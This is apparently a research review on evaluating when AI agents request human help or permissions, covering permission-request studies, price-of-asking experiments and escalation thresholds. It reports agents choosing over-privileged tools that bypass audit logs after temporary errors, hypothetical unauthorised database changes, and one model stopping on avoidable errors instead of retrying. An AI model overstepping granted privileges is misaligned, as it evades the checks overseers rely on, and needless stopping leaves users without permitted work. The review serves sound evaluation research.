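In another condition, the conversation already contained one successful use of the tool. Of the 1,056 questions that the models had stopped answering correctly when the tool was added, they now got 410 right again, but they got 232 others wrong that they had still answered correctly after the tool was added. A run that starts after the agent has used its new shell may therefore differ from one that starts just before, even if the shell makes no difference to the next step.

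A short instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer recovered most of the losses. Llama rose from 38.0% to 83.6%. But the instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B use the tool less often when it needed it (72.4% of the time, down from 94.4%).

These experiments used single questions with one tool each, ran every question once per condition, and tested six models that all date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that already has dozens of tools may be less affected by one more. Still, an evaluator who grants a shell and sees the agent fail can't immediately conclude that lack of access wasn't the obstacle, because adding the tool may itself have hurt the agent's performance. As a control, the evaluator could give the agent a tool of the same general kind that is useless for the task. If success also drops with the useless tool, the evaluator should compare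 the real grant with that lower success rate.

### Permissions requested and permissions used

When an agent asks for several permissions at once, the evaluator can grant them all and see which ones it uses. Researchers made this kind of comparison for other software long before AI agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes Stowaway, which measured unnecessary permission requests by Android apps, and similar studies of browser extensions and Alexa voice assistant programs. In all of these, developers asked for more permissions than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites more extreme figures for business software. In one company's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions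 than they needed.

Suppose the coding agent asks Ines for rights to read, write and delete on staging, and the log of the finished job contains only reads and writes. The unused delete right may still have been necessary. The agent may have asked for it in case the migration went wrong and it had to remove the new column. The evaluator would need many runs, including some in which the migration fails. If the agent never uses a permission in any of them, it could probably have done without it. Rerunning the job without that permission would be a better test than checking the log.

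The comparison is informative only if the agent can't act beyond what it asks for. Pandey and colleagues also studied 6,309 listings for agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that a user adds to an agent. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header did so. Of those 770, 59% understated what the skill could do, which is the opposite of the usual error in Android apps. They attribute the difference to a lack of enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, but a skill can use anything its user's agent can access, even if the skill doesn't list it. Similarly, an agent running on an administrator's account has no practical reason to request anything, so its low request rate would reflect the account it was given.

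An agent that starts with very few permissions has to ask each time it needs another. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this shifts the burden to users, who are then likely to approve broad permissions to get on with the job. The number of requests also depends partly on how finely the permissions are divided, so it can be used to compare two agents only if they start with the same permissions.

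### When a less powerful tool would do

An agent can also use a permission it doesn't need, when a safer way to do the same thing is available. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and audit log. The higher-privilege tools bypass both, for instance by writing directly to the employee database.

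All six tools can do the job. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded cases where they found an ordinary tool insufficient or the difference in privilege unclear. If the ordinary tools were insufficient, an agent could have a good reason to choose a powerful one. But the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

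Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behavior was much more common after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after one ordinary tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35.

In October 2026, a second group tested a simple possible remedy, which was to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through all 544 scenarios under five conditions. The agents got no extra information, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, labels giving each tool's privilege, both the instruction and the labels, or irrelevant labels of the same form giving each tool's typical response time.

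With the privilege labels, the rate of over-privileged runs fell from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B and from 18.6% to 5.7% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The irrelevant labels did not measurably lower the rate for any model, and they raised it to 30.7% for DeepSeek. So the models did respond to the information about privilege, but DeepSeek's increase is another example of harmless-looking text about tools changing an agent's behavior.

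Most of this improvement came from agents delaying their use of a powerful tool rather than avoiding it. The benchmark stops counting once the agent has tried each ordinary tool, so an agent can try all three, get three temporary errors, and then use the powerful tool without penalty, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, the labels reduced Qwen3.5's rate only from 77.2% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek's rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The labels and the instruction together worked considerably better. Qwen3.5 completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% when it had neither. The instruction probably helped because it tells the agent to retry at the same privilege level.

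The exact rates aren't very stable. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the second, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with one order of tools. The finding that errors make many models more likely to choose more powerful tools seems more reliable, because it appears in both studies.

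Both studies measure which tool an agent chooses. Neither gives it a person to ask, so they don't directly test requests for help, but they suggest where unnecessary permission requests might come from. An agent that responds to a lost connection by using an administrator's tool might, if it didn't already have that tool, ask Ines for an administrator's password. The run with help supplied would then be misleading, because the agent would succeed with the password and seem to have needed access when it only had to try again. The evaluator can catch this by adding runs in which the reply to the request is "please retry".

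Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to asking a person for help. In most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often explaining that it had chosen not to use the more powerful tools. This counts as an incomplete task, and the model completed only 19.9% of scenarios in the standard condition. A person might well prefer that report to an unauthorised change in the employee database. But a retry would have worked, so the request for help was usually avoidable. A test could include a person who answers the agent and lets it continue, and could score the agent's caution separately from its failure to retry.

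### When permission is owed

The main objection to all these comparisons is that an agent can be right to ask for permission even when it could succeed without it. In the migration on the real customer database, for example, the agent can already reach the data but should still ask Ines first. The agent succeeds whether the evaluator gives it permission or removes the request, so a simple counterfactual test would classify the request as unnecessary.

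Irreversible actions raise a related problem, even where Ines has given general approval. Suppose the agent wants to delete an old login table, and there is a 1% chance that the accountant still uses it, in which case replacing the data would take 40 hours. The expected loss is 24 minutes, so a two-minute question is worth asking. But 20 reruns without the question have an 82% chance of showing no damage, so an evaluator could easily miss the question's value in a small number of runs.

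The evaluator needs to separately score requests that the agent must make because the person has the authority to decide. The evaluator has to identify these requests before looking at the results, by writing down what the person has already approved and whether that approval covers each action the agent might take. Whether an action is approved is a separate question from whether the task requires it.

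| Does the task require the action? | Has the person approved it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Act without asking again |
| Yes | No | Ask, and act only if the answer is yes |
| No | Yes | Usually leave it alone, without asking |
| No | No | Leave it alone |

The nearest published scheme tests software that stands between an agent and its tools and decides which actions to allow. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents such software with a series of possible actions at each point in a task and compares its decisions with labels fixed in advance. In one task, an agent must raise a standing rent payment to a new amount. Changing that payment is required. Redirecting a different payment to a stranger's account uses the same tool but is excess. Actions that the task permits but does not require fall in between.

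They score these groups separately, as the share of required actions that the software lets through, the share of permitted actions that it blocks, and the share of excess actions that it allows. They weight the last share by harm. A harmless read counts 1, a reversible action that affects somebody else counts 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user counts 9, and an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money counts 27. The separate scores add information to task success, since two of the systems they tested allowed nearly the same weighted share of excess actions even though their agents differed by 37 points in ordinary task completion.

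This scheme would need one change before it could score an agent's requests. Sharma and colleagues label each action by whether the task needs it, and give needed actions a harm weight of zero. The task needs the migration on the real database, so under this scheme the agent could run it without asking, even though Ines hasn't approved it. The evaluator would have to use the table's approval column to decide where the agent must ask, and apply the harm weights to all unapproved actions, including those the task needs.

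Suppose a job leads the agent to four actions that Ines hasn't approved. Three are reversible changes to settings her colleagues share, with a weight of 3 each, and one is an email to every customer, with a weight of 27. The agent asks before changing the settings but sends the email without asking. It asked before three of the four actions, or 75%. By weight, it asked before 9 out of 36, or 25%, which describes what it did much better. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should publish the unweighted count too.

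An agent could get a perfect score on this measure by asking before every action, including each command on staging. The evaluator therefore also needs the share of permission requests that were for actions Ines had already approved. The evaluator can measure both by running the task in two versions, identical except that one includes a sentence in which Ines approves the change to the real database. An agent that asks in 18 of 20 runs without the sentence and in 2 of 20 with it is following her limits. An agent that asks in 18 runs of each version is asking out of habit, and one that asks in 2 runs of each is ignoring the limits. Task completion rates might not distinguish these agents, because all three could complete every task.

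Ines should refuse the request in some of the runs without the sentence. Otherwise, an agent that would run the migration even after a refusal would get full marks for asking.

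## Experiments that change the price of asking

If an evaluator deducts points for every request and raises this price step by step, an agent that wants the highest score should give up its least useful requests first. Ines's answer to request B ("pytest") changed nothing, so the agent should drop that request at any price above zero. Request C, to run the migration, raised the estimated chance of success by 5 percentage points, so the agent should make it at a price of 0.02 points but not at 0.10. Request A, for the staging password, was worth about 0.95 points, so the agent should keep making it until the price is nearly as large as the whole reward for the task.

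Over many tasks, these cut-off points form a curve of the number of requests at each price. Suppose an agent asks for help on 40 of 100 tasks when asking is free. Help adds nothing to the chance of success on 5 of those tasks, 0.05 on 10, and 0.60 on the other 25. A price of 0.02 should cut the number of requests to 35, and a price of 0.10 should cut it to 25. The curve should then stay level until the price reaches 0.60, where it falls to zero. From the early drop, the evaluator could infer that about 15 of the 40 requests were conveniences, without rerunning each task with and without help.

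An evaluator can state the price in the prompt ("each question to Ines costs 0.1 points") and see whether the agent behaves differently. A developer can also deduct the price from the reward during training, so that the agent learns from experience which requests are worth the price. In both cases, the agent's response to the price shows how much it needs help only if the agent can weigh the price against the benefit of asking. Many models seem unable to do that when the price appears only in the prompt.

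### Seven models that ask at a guaranteed loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 2,291 exam-style questions. Each question had four answer options and a fifth option to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert deducted a fixed fee and a "waiting cost" from the score, even if the expert was wrong.

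The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), the fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2) and the waiting cost (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5). These values give 54 combinations, and each model was tested on every question under all of them.

To work out when each model should ask for help, the researchers measured its confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention an expert. They took the probability the model gave its top answer and adjusted it, using 1,000 other questions, to match how often such answers were right. A model should ask only when its confidence is below 70%, if the expert is right 80% of the time, there is no fee, and the penalty for waiting is 0.1.

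With a waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a model should never ask, however unsure it is, because a correct expert answer scores at most −0.5 and the model's own wrong answer scores 0. All seven models still asked, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Asking was also the worse choice with a penalty of 0.8, because the best expert was then worth an average of 0.15 points, while a blind guess among four options averages 0.25. The models asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of those trials.

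Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10.1 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Instead, asking rose by 12.0 to 14.4 points in four of the seven models, and the largest decrease was 0.6 points. As the cost rose further, only Gemma-4-E4B-it asked noticeably less, dropping from 62.0% of trials at 0.1 to 56.0% at 1.5.

The models asked more when they were less sure of the answer, but they almost ignored how good the help was. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38.3% to 97.9% of the tenth of questions they were least sure about, and on 0% to 52.0% of the tenth they were most sure about. When the accuracy of a free expert rose from 60% to 95%, their rate of asking should have risen by 42.0 to 72.4 percentage points, but it changed by between −4.3 and +5.6. An evaluator who never varied the terms of the help would miss this, and could easily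 mistake the models' response to their own uncertainty for good judgement.

The seven models aren't a random sample, because You et al. included only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80%-accurate expert was free. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so each model had to decide in its first token. The questions were multiple-choice and the expert was hypothetical, which is very different from the situation of an agent halfway through a database migration.

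A broader comparison covered 46 models from nine developers, including the proprietary GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, using an expert who was right 80% of the time and no fixed fee. When asking guaranteed a loss, 28 of the 46 models still asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 asked on more than half. These counts include only models whose whole confidence interval was above the threshold. The failure is therefore common but not universal. Differences between individual models deserve little weight because some models answered only 100 questions at each price and the response format varied across models.

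The models may also have asked more often in the main experiment because consulting was always option 5, the last one. In a later experiment with 512 school science questions, the researchers rotated the labels. At a waiting cost of 1.5 and with an 80% expert, Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of questions, but Gemma-4-E4B-it asked on only 12.3%, down from 56.0% in the main experiment. The questions were different too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, but a bias towards the last option could explain part of Gemma's higher rate in the main experiment.

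### What the models were responding to

With no points at stake, telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the rate of asking by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points in five of the seven models. Extending the wait to 10 seconds reduced it by 8.1 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by less than 2 in two others. For some models, mentioning a wait of 0 seconds therefore changed the rate as much as extending the wait to 10 seconds did.

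Another control deducted points for answering alone instead of for consulting. Introducing a small deduction of this kind should make a model ask more. In six of the seven models, moving the deduction changed the response by less than it should have. Qwen3-32B's response changed by about the right amount, but it was also one of the four models that asked more when a deduction for asking was first introduced. It may have some grasp of which choice loses points and also tend to ask more whenever a prompt mentions a deduction.

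The most useful control removed the exam questions and gave the models 400 sets of numbers, each listing the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price. All seven models could pick out the price (97.4% to 100% right) and tell which of two numbers was larger (98.5% to 100%). But they chose the action with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, on a scale where always choosing the same action would give 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, they were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their errors therefore came mostly from subtracting the price from the expert's accuracy.

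Supplying the finished calculation as a fix can make the model less accurate when it also has a question to answer. In the science experiment, under the original wording, adding a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from consulting reduced the accuracy of its own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points. Unrelated text of the same length reduced accuracy much less.

You et al. also used activation patching on three of the models. They copied a model's internal state from a run with one price into a run of the same question with another price, and checked whether the decision changed as if the price itself had changed. Random disturbances of the same size served as a control. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, copying the state at the point where the prompt gives the price reproduced the effect of introducing a price. In this experiment, that effect was to make both models ask slightly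 more often, so the price influenced the decision, but in the wrong direction. Half of the 36 comparisons across models, positions and wordings gave significant effects in both directions. This is decent evidence that the models don't simply ignore the price, but it doesn't explain why they mishandle it.

Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could call a tool that returned a larger model's answer, which the prompt described as 64% accurate. The researchers kept all the answers fixed and used a simple rule outside the model to choose between them by comparing expected scores. The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices.

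A cruder rule, which used one overall accuracy figure for each model instead of its confidence on each question, did just as well (0.185 to 0.276). This is less surprising given that in at least 7 of the 18 cost conditions, the price alone determines the right choice for every question. For example, it is never worth paying 0.8 points for an expert who is right 64% of the time. The result is useful to someone building an agent, but it also limits the price test. If a developer has built such a rule into the agent, requests will respond to the price automatically, and the curve can't be used to infer what the model would do if left to decide.

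### Escalation thresholds and extended thinking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reported more encouraging results on stated costs. The study asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Most prompts included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made its prediction, then chose in a second turn whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human.

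When no costs were stated, every model escalated less often as the hint's accuracy rose, but the models started from very different escalation rates. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicts that they would escalate most cases even when the hint is certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold.

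On identical cases, GPT-5-nano would therefore escalate far more often than GPT-5-mini, which is another reason not to infer offloading from a request rate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that acting on a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating. At 75% accuracy, the expected penalty for acting is 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as for escalating, so a model should escalate below 75% and act above it. They also tested extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before replying. The figures give the share of decisions that followed the 75% rule.

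| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated cost, little or no thinking | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated cost and more thinking | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change had much effect alone, but together they added 16.8 points. The thinking runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the gains are rough estimates.

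Extended thinking is the most obvious reason this study found an effect of stated costs and You and colleagues mostly didn't. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-9B gained only 1.9 points from the stated cost, which fits the flat responses of the seven models. GPT-5-mini gained 11.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI doesn't let users turn the model's reasoning off completely.

The tasks also differed. In the escalation study, the model could read its chance of being right from the hint, and it made its prediction before deciding whether to escalate. In the exam study, it had to judge its own chance, and it used a single token either to ask or to give one of four answers. Having to judge its own chance can't be the whole explanation, since the seven models also did badly in the numbers-only task, where the prompt supplied every figure.

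The two studies also differ in whether the stated costs should have made the models ask more or less. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B started with thresholds far below 75%, so they escalated too rarely and needed to ask more. The seven models in the exam study needed to ask less. A model that asks more whenever a prompt mentions a cost would therefore look better in the escalation study and worse in the exam study, even if it never weighed the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried only one cost ratio in these prompting experiments, so their results don't rule this out. They could test for it by telling the models that an error costs only 1.25 times as much as escalating, which lowers the correct threshold to 20%. A model that takes the costs into account should then almost stop escalating.

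Models can also be insensitive to penalties in the opposite direction, answering when they should decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes tests in which models could decline to answer and the stated penalty for errors kept rising. Even when the best policy was to decline most questions, the models still answered nearly all of them. If a tendency to avoid work explained why models respond so little to penalties, these models should have declined often, because declining was easy. Difficulty in using stated penalties explains both results more simply.

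### Prices learned in training

Models respond to prices much better after training on them. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to handle ambiguous questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The assistant could guess, give both answers, or ask which team the user meant. The prompt stated a cost α for each clarifying question and a cost β for each word of the final answer, and the reward was

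accuracy − α × (questions asked) − β × (words in the answer)

During training, the assistant had many conversations about each question with a second model that played the user, under different penalties. For each pair of penalties, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the question's meanings, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging prevents the assistant from learning to guess just because a guess happened to be right.

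The trained assistant changed its behaviour as the stated costs changed, even at values it had not seen in training. Models that only had the costs explained in the prompt did not, even when they reasoned step by step about which action would score best. This is slightly at odds with the gains from extended thinking in the escalation study. The difference may be because the main model here, Gemma 2 9B, is older and reasoned only because it was prompted to.

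The option of giving both answers also affects how to interpret a price curve. When the price of questions rose but the price of words stayed low, the assistant could list both meanings instead of asking. Requests may therefore fall because the agent has another way to deal with its uncertainty, even though the user's answer would have been just as valuable.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had similar success with training. They taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model made the right decision in every test, including on film recommendations, a subject it hadn't trained on. But it still needed to be given the accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same arithmetic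 correctly. Its decisions were then right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of 4. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) handles estimation as a separate step. It first estimates the relevant probabilities, then gives them to the agent to weigh against the cost of exploring further.

You and colleagues trained three of their models with three different methods. Average regret fell by 59% to 87%, from between 0.100 and 0.129 points per question to between 0.016 and 0.041. But the trained models were less consistent. An expert who is right 80% of the time at a price of 0.1 and one who is right 90% of the time at a price of 0.2 both leave an expected score of 0.70, so a model should treat them alike. The researchers put conditions with the same expected score into groups of three. The models' decisions differed within 5% to 10% of the groups before training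 and within 11% to 31% afterwards.

The loss of consistency after training is less worrying than it sounds, because a model that always asks is perfectly consistent. Before training, the models rarely switched between asking and answering when the expected score from consulting moved past their own confidence. After training, they switched more often and closer to the right point, which created more chances to be inconsistent.

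The reduction in regret also overstates how much the models learned about prices. As a control, You and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with the wrong prices, so that it couldn't learn what a price means. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for the same method with the correct prices. The control probably just learned to ask less, and its regret rose when they charged for answering without help, which made asking more the right response. An evaluator who trains an agent on prices should therefore include a test in which the agent should ask more.

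When a penalty for asking reduces requests, the change in success rate indicates whether the agent needed them. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to decide when a cheaper Gemini model should get advice from a stronger one. The controller was rewarded for task success, minus a penalty for each consultation. When they raised the penalty setting from 0.10 to 0.50, consultations on a set of software tasks fell from 2.78 to 1.55 per task, and success fell from 48.0% to 29.3%. If the controller had cut only unnecessary consultations, success would have stayed about the same, so many of the lost ones must have been useful. The adviser was a model, not a person, and the researchers estimated the results at the higher setting from runs recorded at the lower one, so they are only a rough guide to how a fully retrained agent would behave.

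### Policies with the price built in

An agent can also calculate whether each question is worth its price. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model assign probabilities to what the user might want and propose a few questions. For each question, the model predicted the possible replies and re-estimated the probabilities after each one. The agent then calculated each question's value of information, subtracted the price, and asked the question with the highest net value if that value was positive. Otherwise it acted on what it knew.

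The policy was tested on flight recommendations, online shopping and two guessing games. A correct guess earned 1 point in the animal game and 10 in the medical diagnosis game. The figures are the average number of questions per task.

| Task | GPT-4.1, price 0.01 | GPT-4.1, price 0.05 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, price 0.01 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an animal | 11.80 | 11.46 | 8.48 | 4.20 |
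| Medical diagnosis | 8.07 | 7.99 | 7.63 | 6.99 |
| Choosing a flight | 1.49 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| Online shopping | 2.95 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 1.20 |

Gemini's results in the two games are close to the expected curve. The higher price halved the number of questions it asked about animals, where little was at stake, and hardly changed the number it asked about patients. GPT-4.1 barely changed how often it asked in either game, although it asked fewer questions about flights and shopping.

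The policy also had trouble at higher prices. In the guessing games with Gemini, it outscored every alternative up to a price of 0.05. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, while a rule that stopped asking at a fixed level of confidence scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, so the agent would have done better to ask nothing. The policy evidently overestimated the value of its questions. One likely reason is that it always picks the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Dong and colleagues also found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

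Even an agent that weighs costs perfectly may respond to a higher fee in ways that look wrong. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* presents a model in which a higher fee for submitting a question makes an agent search the records for longer before it asks. In one worked example, where each period of delay costs 1, the agent should ask immediately if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The agent still asks eventually if the records don't contain the answer. An evaluator should therefore record how much the agent tried before asking, as well as whether it asked.

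More surprisingly, the same model implies that an agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner and more often. Suppose there's a 50% chance that the records contain the missing requirement, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because waiting wastes its time, and it needs the person in 50% of cases. An agent that still has one piece of independent work should submit its question at once. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent works. If not, the agent searches, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The person answers this second agent in 75% of cases, although both agents behave optimally and face the same fees.

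The price of a question also depends on whether other tasks are waiting for the same person. If two tasks are stuck and the person is available half the time, answering one delays the other by two periods on average. Nearly all the experiments here use a fixed price per question, which is too low when the person is busy and too high when they are idle. In a case study with purchasing tasks run by GPT-6.1 Sol agents, a central policy decided when to search or ask. Where the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks under a policy that took these delays into account, and 4.0 under one that ignored them. Costs were 11.2% lower on average under the first policy, but they varied so much between the ten sets that the saving is uncertain.

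### Telling inability from offloading

An agent that asks equally often at every price isn't necessarily offloading. It may be unable to weigh the price, or the points may be unrelated to anything its training rewarded. The exam study is also poor evidence of offloading because the model typed a single digit whether it asked or answered, so asking saved it no effort. The habit could still have come from training in which asking did save effort, but the experiment doesn't test that.

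Suppose the coding agent asks Ines to run the migration in 14 of 20 runs, both when asking is free and when the prompt sets a 0.50-point penalty for it. Her help adds perhaps 0.05 points to the score, so the agent should have stopped asking when the penalty applied. Three more sets of runs would help distinguish an agent that can't weigh the penalty from one that asks to save itself effort.

| Change to the test | If the agent can't weigh the price | If it asks to save effort |
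|---|---|---|
| Give it the same numbers with no work to hand over | It often picks the lower-scoring choice | It picks the higher-scoring choice |
| Tell it which choice scores higher | Requests fall | Requests continue |
| Make asking as laborious as the work | Requests continue | Requests fall |

For the last of these, the evaluator could require the agent to fill in a form for Ines with the exact command, the folder and the expected output, which takes at least as much effort as running the command. If requests fall from 14 to 3 with the form but stay at 14 when the agent knows that running the command itself scores higher, the agent is probably offloading work. The opposite pattern suggests that it couldn't work out the trade-off.

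Each of these controls can give misleading results. An agent may obey "running it yourself scores higher" as an order, whatever its reason for asking before. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the expected scores of both choices without recommending either. The scores should go in a separate step before the work begins, since score information in the same prompt made the models' answers worse in the exam study. A long form may also remind the agent that it already has everything it needs to run the command, which would reduce requests even if the agent had not been asking to save effort.

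Repeating the test with extended thinking switched on can show whether a flat curve reflects a failure of calculation, which is likely if the agent asks less as the charge rises only when thinking is on. The evaluator should also run a version that charges the agent for working alone instead of for asking. An agent that weighs the charge will ask less when it is charged for asking and more when it is charged for working alone. An agent that asks more in both versions is reacting to the mention of a charge.

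If the training reward left out the person's time, the agent may have learned to ask for help more than it needs to, and the experiments above can't test for that. A developer who suspects this could train two copies of the agent that differ only in whether the reward deducts for the person's time, then compare their requests and success rates at the same stated price. If the copy trained with the deduction asks Ines to run far fewer scripts and completes just as many tasks, leaving out her time probably encouraged the other copy's extra requests.

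An agent that needs permission to act should not act without it, however high the price of asking. If a charge of 0.50 points leads the agent to change the real customer database without asking, it has skipped a necessary request and taken an unauthorised action. When the charge exceeds the value of the task, the agent should leave the database alone and report that the job is unfinished. An evaluator who varies the price should therefore include some tasks that require permission, and check what the agent does when it stops asking.

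## Counting human help in benchmarks and with simulated users

Counting requests takes much less work than rerunning tasks or varying a price, because the logs of an ordinary benchmark run already contain the requests. Four measures are common. Questions per task is the number of requests divided by the number of tasks. The share of tasks with any request counts each such task once, however often the agent asked. The share of steps done by the person covers clicks, commands and other actions, so it measures the person's labour but not the information they provide. The share of transfers is the fraction of tasks that the agent permanently hands over to a person.

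These counts can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents, Kestrel and Heron, each work through the same 100 tasks, which take 2,000 steps in total. Kestrel asks three factual questions on each of 25 tasks and transfers ten of those tasks. Heron makes one request on each of 40 tasks, always asking the person to run something that takes five commands, and transfers two of those tasks.

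| Count | Kestrel | Heron | Looks more independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 0.75 | 0.40 | Heron |
| Tasks with any request | 25% | 40% | Kestrel |
| Steps done by the person | 0% | 10% | Kestrel |
| Tasks transferred | 10% | 2% | Heron |

Kestrel's 0% is particularly misleading because the log ends at the transfer and leaves out all the work the person then did to finish ten whole tasks.

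An agent that fails early looks independent on all four counts because it stops before it would need help. Suppose every task requires a password at the tenth step. An agent that reaches that step on 90 of 100 tasks, and asks each time, has a request rate of 90%. An agent that fails by the fifth step on 70 tasks and asks on the other 30 has a rate of 30%, although it also asks every time it needs the password. Counting requests only among runs that reached the tenth step would give both agents a rate of 100%.

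Failed tasks can also raise the number of help requests, because an agent that runs longer has more opportunities to ask. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a web agent designed to work alongside a person, reports a median running time of 237 seconds for failed tasks on one benchmark and 114 seconds for successful ones.

### Two systems that publish intervention counts

A count of requests misses help that the agent never asked for. If Ines notices that the agent is about to edit the wrong file and takes over, the log contains an intervention but no request. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts this kind of help. Its browser extension shows the person each step the agent proposes, then carries it out within five seconds unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent, do any number of steps by hand, and give back control. Each takeover counts as one intervention.

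They tested it on 27 web tasks, with three of the authors as the people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success with a person | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Steps done by the person, per task | 1.14 of 7.50 (15%) | 4.15 of 8.92 (47%) |
| Tasks the agent finished itself, with a person available | 52% | 5% |

The much weaker Llama model needed about 1.6 times as many interventions as GPT-4o and 3.6 times as many human steps. Each intervention added about the same number of successful tasks for both models (0.64 and 0.67), but each human step added 0.41 with GPT-4o and only 0.19 with Llama. Reporting only the number of interventions would hide the fact that Llama's helpers did nearly half the work and finished almost every task.

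The authors also did the tasks without an agent, and succeeded 89% of the time in about ten steps. Working with Llama saved them more than half their steps but slightly lowered their success rate. With so few tasks, differences of six or eight points don't mean much.

The bigger limitation is that the person, not the agent, decided when help was needed. Huq and colleagues observed that people often stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked something obviously wrong. The agent might have recovered unaided in some of those runs. The counts also leave out the attention people spent watching every proposed step. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) used the same extension to collect more sessions, again letting people intervene whenever they wished, so counts from both sets of sessions depend partly on how patient the people were.

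In *Magentic-UI*, the agent asked for help from a language model playing the user. The agent ran on GPT-4o and worked on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The simulated user was either o4-mini, a stronger model, or GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each task.

| | Alone | With the stronger model | With the informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30.3% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
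| Tasks on which the agent asked for help | – | 4.3% | 10% |
| Requests per task with any request | – | 1.7 | 1.1 |

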